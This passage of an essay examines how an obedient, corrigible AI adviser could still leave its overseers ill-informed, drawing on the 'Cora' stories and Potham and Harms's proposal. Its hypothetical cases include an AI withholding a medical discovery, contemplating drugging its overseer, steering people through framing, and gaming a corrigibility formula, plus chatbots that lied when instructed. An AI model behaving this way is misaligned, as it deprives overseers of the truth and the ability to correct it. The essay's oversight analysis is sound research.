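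Cora also reports much smaller things. After she tells Prince that she has blown out a candle and pulled a rusty nail out of the garage wall, he complains that she is bothering him with trivia. They agree on when she should interrupt him, what can wait for a convenient moment, and what she should only write in her journal, which he can read whenever he likes. She also gets him to set a date to review the arrangement.

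Every ruler needs some arrangement like this, because nobody can listen to everything, but its drawbacks are hard for him to see. Suppose Cora notices 1,000 things in a month, ten of which matter, and she can't always tell which. At first she reports nine of the ten and 5% of the trivial ones. After Prince complains, she reports six of the ten and 1% of the trivial ones.

| | Reports Prince hears | Reports that matter | Important things he misses |
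|---|---|---|---|
| Before he complains | 59 | 9 | 1 |
| After he complains | 16 | 6 | 4 |

This looks like an improvement to Prince, since 38% of Cora's reports are now worth hearing, up from 15%. She has not lied to him or complimented him, but he knows less than he did. He could find the four missing reports only by reading the journal.

In the next story, Cora finds strong evidence that the god Prince worships does not exist, and she thinks the news might leave him too depressed to function normally. She asks him how, in general, she should handle information of this kind, and he tells her to consult a trusted friend of his about how to break it gently. If he had told her to simply say what she had found, she would have.

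This is considerate, but it makes Prince choose a rule without knowing what the rule is for. It also makes the friend a kind of courtier, who decides what Prince hears and when, much as Saddam's secretary did, and who may have his own reasons to keep Prince happy. An overseer who seemed fragile would hear the least, because Cora weighs how badly the truth would affect him.

In another story, Prince reads in Cora's journal that she has discovered a cheap and effective way to treat stomach ulcers with rice flour. He asks why she never mentioned it. She says she was looking for ways to make him money and saw no profit in this one. When he asks about the good it could do, she says she doesn't care about that, and that leaving his attention free seemed more useful than telling him. He orders her to make an exception for subjects of large humanitarian interest.

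The officials in Xinyang hid a famine because they were afraid. Cora, who fears nothing, keeps quiet about the treatment because sick people matter to her only through Prince. He could write the exception only because he happened to read the right page of her journal. A superintelligence's journal might be too long for its overseers to read in a lifetime, so they would have to think of most of the exceptions in advance. Machiavelli's prince had the same problem with counsellors who could speak only when he asked.

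Another of the stories comes closest to describing isolation. Prince used to exercise and spend time outdoors, but once Cora does all the heavy work, he stays inside and sits. She handles each task as it comes without attending to the pattern, and doesn't think the change worth mentioning until he is less happy and less healthy. If Prince had been giving up his friends instead of exercise, she might have noticed just as late.

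### An adviser nobody can bribe

Even so, Cora would be a better source than most ministers. The worker in Prendergast's model slants his report because his pay depends on it, and the able vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model is dangerous because an enemy can bribe him. An AI that wanted nothing except to remain correctable would have no use for a bribe or a promotion. Its overseers would no longer have to trade competence for loyalty, since they could have the most capable adviser in the world without fearing a coup.

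Such an AI would also volunteer some information. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) calls for "active transparency", meaning that the AI explains its reasoning, doubts and possible flaws to its overseer without being asked. It would also ask for advice before doing anything ambiguous or hard to reverse. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that corrigibility includes telling people important facts. What an overseer is told would then depend heavily on who decides which facts are important, as the ulcer treatment shows.

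An AI could also bypass the chain of officials who each add 10% to the harvest. Harms pointed out in the interview that an AI could talk privately with a billion people, which even the best-known person can't do. He raised this as something that might upset society, but overseers could use it to ask every farmer what he had grown. The farmers would know whose AI was asking, though, and might distort their answers. The AI could check some answers against satellite pictures or hospital records. It would have more trouble finding out whether people thought the overseers were governing well, unless it could read their faces or private messages, and people who knew that it could might learn to guard those too.

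Rulers already get much of their thinking from others. American politicians spend so much time raising money that they rely heavily on staff and lobbyists to tell them which policies would be good. An AI would be worth having if it were just better informed and less self-interested than the people it replaced, which would not be hard.

### How overseers could still cut themselves off

The danger comes mostly from the AI's obedience. An overseer who disliked a subject could order the AI to stop mentioning it, and he might do so without meaning to. In an example from Potham and Harms, someone tells an AI to maximise a company's profits, and the AI asks over what period, by what methods, and whether it should point out possible harm to outsiders. A busy owner could say no to the last question, forget having done so, and hear nothing from the AI about such harm.

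An overseer could also choose how the AI talked to him. If he found it discouraging, he might on a bad day add an instruction like the one that made Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot more flattering, and leave it in place for years.

The AI might even give up knowledge for its overseer's sake. Cora notices that her thoughts about biology and medicine are becoming too complicated for Prince to follow, so he would be unable to correct them. She offers to teach him the basics, write a book on what she thinks, and forget some of her more unusual beliefs in favor of the conventional view. Prince agrees to all of it. Forgetting makes sense if those beliefs are wrong, but if they are right, Prince has lost discoveries because he couldn't understand them, and neither he nor Cora will remember what they were.

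An obedient AI could also misinform the public. Harms contrasts Cora with Ink, an AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. Ink is his example of an AI that is not corrigible. Overseers could therefore have a corrigible AI fill the country with falsehoods that suited them. When they later asked for the public's opinion, they would hear some of those falsehoods repeated back.

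Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights. Cora thinks this is bad for him, partly because he can't correct her while he is drunk. She considers drugging him to change the habit and believes he would be glad afterwards, but she rejects this as too close to taking power from him. Instead she explains her concerns to him at a good moment. He refuses to change, as she expected, and tells her to be even more careful about changing his values without his consent.

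A good human friend might have nagged him, enlisted his sister, or refused to come round on Fridays. Some of this is manipulative, and people who care about each other do it all the time. An AI far more persuasive than any friend would have good reason to hold back from such tactics, but then an overseer who wanted to ignore a problem would need to refuse only once.

A superintelligence may not be able to give bad news without steering the listener. Suppose a dam will probably kill 2,000 of the 100,000 people in a valley. The AI could tell its overseer that 2,000 people will probably die, or that 98% will probably be safe. Both are true, and the AI could predict that he will cancel the dam if he hears the first and build it if he hears the second. Harms makes a similar point about an AI that merely follows orders. If it can ask its overseer to confirm an order in several reasonable ways,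 and only some would change his mind, the order doesn't determine which one to use. He thinks a properly corrigible AI would try harder to avoid manipulation, but it would still have to choose its words. It could give both versions every time, but a complicated decision might have thousands of versions.

### Advice that presidents can't use

To benefit from honest advice, a listener must also be able to tell when to take it. An AI safety researcher became more pessimistic about how useful AI advisers would be after reading two critical books on the White House, one about Joe Biden and one about Donald Trump's first term. He thought both books had an agenda, so he relied on what they had in common.

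Presidents discourage disloyalty because they have to look out for people who want to sabotage them, perhaps to help a rival faction. They have also won many contests to reach the top, which took luck and a readiness to double down on whatever had worked before. A president with this history can still accept a plain new fact, but when the facts are less clear, he will struggle to judge how seriously to take someone who disagrees with him. The researcher expected autocratic governments to be worse.

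A made-up example shows why winners are hard to advise. Suppose 1,024 ambitious people each ignore their advisers at five turning points, and the advisers are right three times out of four. On average, 256 people get through the first turning point, 64 get through the second, and only one gets through all five and becomes president. He remembers his advisers being wrong all five times, and he has never met the 1,023 people who failed because they ignored good advice.

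An obedient AI would help with the first difficulty because it would have no faction, but only if the overseers were sure of that. If they suspected it of hidden aims, they could mistake a true report for part of a plot, as Stalin did. The second difficulty would remain. The AI could tell the president about the 1,023 people who failed, but he remembers doing well by ignoring that kind of advice.

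Politicians also want their advisers to lie for them, or at least to keep quiet about what they know. The same researcher gave six chatbots a standing instruction to claim that a company worth $10 million was worth $100 million, then asked each what the company was worth. Two lied, two told the truth and two dodged the question. He tested each model only once, and the models are no longer new, so the result shows only that their developers had not settled on one approach. A president might keep his secrets from an adviser that never lied, and it would then advise him without knowing them. If the adviser did lie for him, nobody else could rely on its word, including people who might use it to show him that he was wrong.

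### Approval at every step

An older worry is about AI systems that learn from people's approval, as today's chatbots partly do. *Reframing misaligned AGI's* compares a superintelligence trained this way to a well-meaning friend who misses important nuances and dismisses the concerns people raise with him.

In a thought experiment from 2018, a team builds an AI that tries to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It prevents a war, cures diseases and lets people move into a virtual world, where they ask for one improvement after another until nearly everyone has chosen to spend eternity in perfect bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help the animals suffering in the wild. The AI agrees that the people in the virtual world would have wanted to help if they had thought about it before choosing bliss. But it won't tell them about the animals, because they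 would now strongly disapprove of any interruption.

Those people are completely isolated, though nobody forced or deceived them and they endorsed each change at the time. The author first argued that such an AI would have a reason to turn people into yes-men who would approve of whatever it did. This would reverse the courtier problem, because the ruler would be the one agreeing with his adviser.

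A critic objected that an AI that picks the suggestion people would like most today is not trying to make them easier to please tomorrow. The author accepted this and withdrew the claim about yes-men, but still thought that such an AI would change people in ways they wouldn't have wanted beforehand. A great many sequences of suggestions could win approval at every step yet lead to very different outcomes.

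Suppose an overseer spends 20 hours a week with people who don't work for him. Each month his AI suggests dropping or shortening a few tiresome appointments, which cuts the remaining time by 5%, and he gladly agrees. After a year he spends nearly 11 hours a week with them. After five years he spends less than one, though neither he nor the AI ever decided that he should stop seeing people.

### Doubts about the plan itself

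All this assumes that someone could build Cora. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the most promising target, though he would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until researchers understand much more. In 2025 he described serious flaws in his own proposal, including one in a formula meant to express corrigibility mathematically.

The formula measures an overseer's power, which the AI would try to increase. It starts with how well the result satisfies a particular wish when the overseer acts on that wish, and subtracts how well the result satisfies the same wish when he acts on a different one. The difference should be large only if the AI responds to what he does.

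Suppose Prince is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink he wants is worth 1 to him, the other drink 0, and a ruined house −10. An AI that always brings what he asks for scores 1 − 0 = 1 when the two wishes in the formula differ and 0 when they are the same, or 0.5 on average. A second AI obeys Prince when he asks for something he doesn't really want and ruins the house when he asks for what he does want. It can do this because the formula lets it compare his request with his real wish. When the two wishes differ, it scores 1 − (−10) = 11. When they are the same, the damage counts once on each side and cancels out, so its average is 5.5. The second AI therefore scores higher, and because people usually ask for what they want, Prince would get the ruined house.

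Harms noticed the mistake in the formula while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. As far as he knew, no other reader had spotted it, and few people had checked the formula closely. He considered several repairs, found drawbacks in each, and concluded that it was best to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale. Overseers might have no colleague who would ask them to work through such a problem.

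He also came to doubt his earlier hope that a nearly corrigible AI could be improved bit by bit until it was fully corrigible. Fixing a small flaw in its behaviour might require a completely different design.

His third doubt concerns testing. A mechanic can change parts until an engine stops making a grinding noise, but the fault may still be there. He can find out by driving the car, whereas with a superintelligence that test might be the last one anybody could make. Similarly, if developers corrected an AI every time they caught it slightly distorting the truth, until they no longer caught it, they still wouldn't know whether it had become honest or only harder to catch. Plutarch's tests for flatterers would have the same weakness if the AI could recognise them.

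There is little experimental evidence to counter these doubts. According to Wilbin's summary of the interview, essentially nobody had tested the idea, and there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers.

### Duties to report

Potham and Harms propose certifying overseers for technical skill, ethics and decision-making, and making them legally liable. They would require audits, public-style logs and review boards where the stakes are high, and set technical limits that no overseer could remove.

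People would be tested for the certificate before they held this kind of power, while they still had colleagues to contradict them. Audits and liability would work only while a court could still punish an overseer. The list mostly covers overseers' conduct and includes little about what they know.

A more direct safeguard would be a standing order that the AI report certain things even if nobody asks. These might include deaths from hunger, evidence against the overseers' favourite policies, and the hours they spend with people who don't depend on them. A record of those hours would have revealed the overseer who was dropping his appointments.

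But a corrigible AI obeys later orders over earlier ones. Potham and Harms propose testing for this by giving an AI detailed instructions and checking that it drops them when its overseer tells it something different. An AI that kept reporting after its overseer told it to stop would fail this test, so a duty to report would last only until the overseer got tired of it.

Two rules might make the duty last longer without making the AI disobedient. An order for silence could take effect only after a month, so that nobody could impose one in a moment of anger. A group of overseers could also require that all of them agree to the order. In one of the Cora stories, Prince shares control of Cora with a man named Harry, who tells her one night to stop obeying Prince. She refuses unless Prince agrees too. If each of five overseers had a 30% chance of wanting to suppress a report, and they decided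 independently, the chance that all five would want to is about 1 in 400. If they all thought alike, the chance would be 30%.

The reports should also go to all the overseers at once. In Harms's example, when Harry orders Cora to shut down so that he can alter her, she shouts to wake Prince and then obeys. Harms adds that a real system would probably have a physical off switch, which Harry could have used without waking anyone.

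### Ten copies and one opinion

An overseer who asked more copies of his AI for a second opinion would not correct a mistake that the copies share. Their answers might differ, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and the result could look like a vote. But if the model calls a certain bad plan sound 80% of the time, ten copies will produce about eight approvals and a thousand copies about 800. Asking more copies would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model approves the plan.

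Advisers from separate developers would be more useful than copies of one adviser because they would make different mistakes. Suppose each of two advisers is wrong about one plan in five. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong 4% of the time and both right 64% of the time, so when they agree there is only a 6% chance that they are wrong. They will disagree the other 32% of the time, which gives the overseer a reason to look more closely. Two identical copies would never disagree, and the chance that they were wrong would stay at 20%.

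Most real advisers would fall in between. Suppose ten of them estimate a harvest, each is typically off by 20 million tonnes, and the overseer averages their estimates. If r is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the average is typically off by 20 × √((1 + 9r) / 10) million tonnes.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average, in million tonnes | Number of fully independent advisers who would do as well |
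|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 |

Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent advisers would. Companies that train their models on much the same text and copy one another's methods might easily produce models with errors that strongly correlated. Advisers that drew on the same sensors and records would also share any errors in those sources.

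Keeping the advisers separate would be hard. Overseers who had one superintelligence would be tempted to let it design the others, which could pass its flaws on to them. The overseers could also order every adviser to be encouraging, in which case building them separately would not help. Each additional superintelligence would also increase the risk that at least one was not obedient.

### Human critics

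People make different mistakes from machines, and they know things about their own lives that nobody has recorded. Overseers could keep a group of human critics with a right to regular meetings, full access to the AI's journal, and an income for life. They might choose the critics by lot for fixed terms, so that nobody could win a place by flattery or keep one by being agreeable. Critics would trust the income only if no single overseer could cancel it, and without that trust they would be careful about what they said.

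The critics could also do the job that Prince gave to his trusted friend and decide with the AI how to break painful news. A group that changed every few years would be harder for an overseer to win over than one old friend, and less likely to decide that the overseer was better off not knowing.

Having critics would not make overseers listen to them. In experiments by See and colleagues, people who had merely remembered having power gave less weight to advice, and overseers would have a brilliant AI to consult instead. On most questions, they would be right to believe a superintelligence over a retired bus driver. But the bus driver would be worth hearing on whether his town was a good place to live and whether he recognised the AI's description of it.

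The critics might also come to depend on the AI. People who work with chatbots already report hearing "even AI agrees" used to settle arguments. This can happen even with an honest and accurate model, because people tend to adopt well-written answers that fit what they already think. A critic who prepared for each meeting by asking the overseers' AI what to say would add no more than another copy of it would. Forbidding him to use it would keep his opinions his own, but he might then understand too little of what the AI was doing to find its mistakes. An AI from a different developer would help him more, if the overseers still allowed one to exist.
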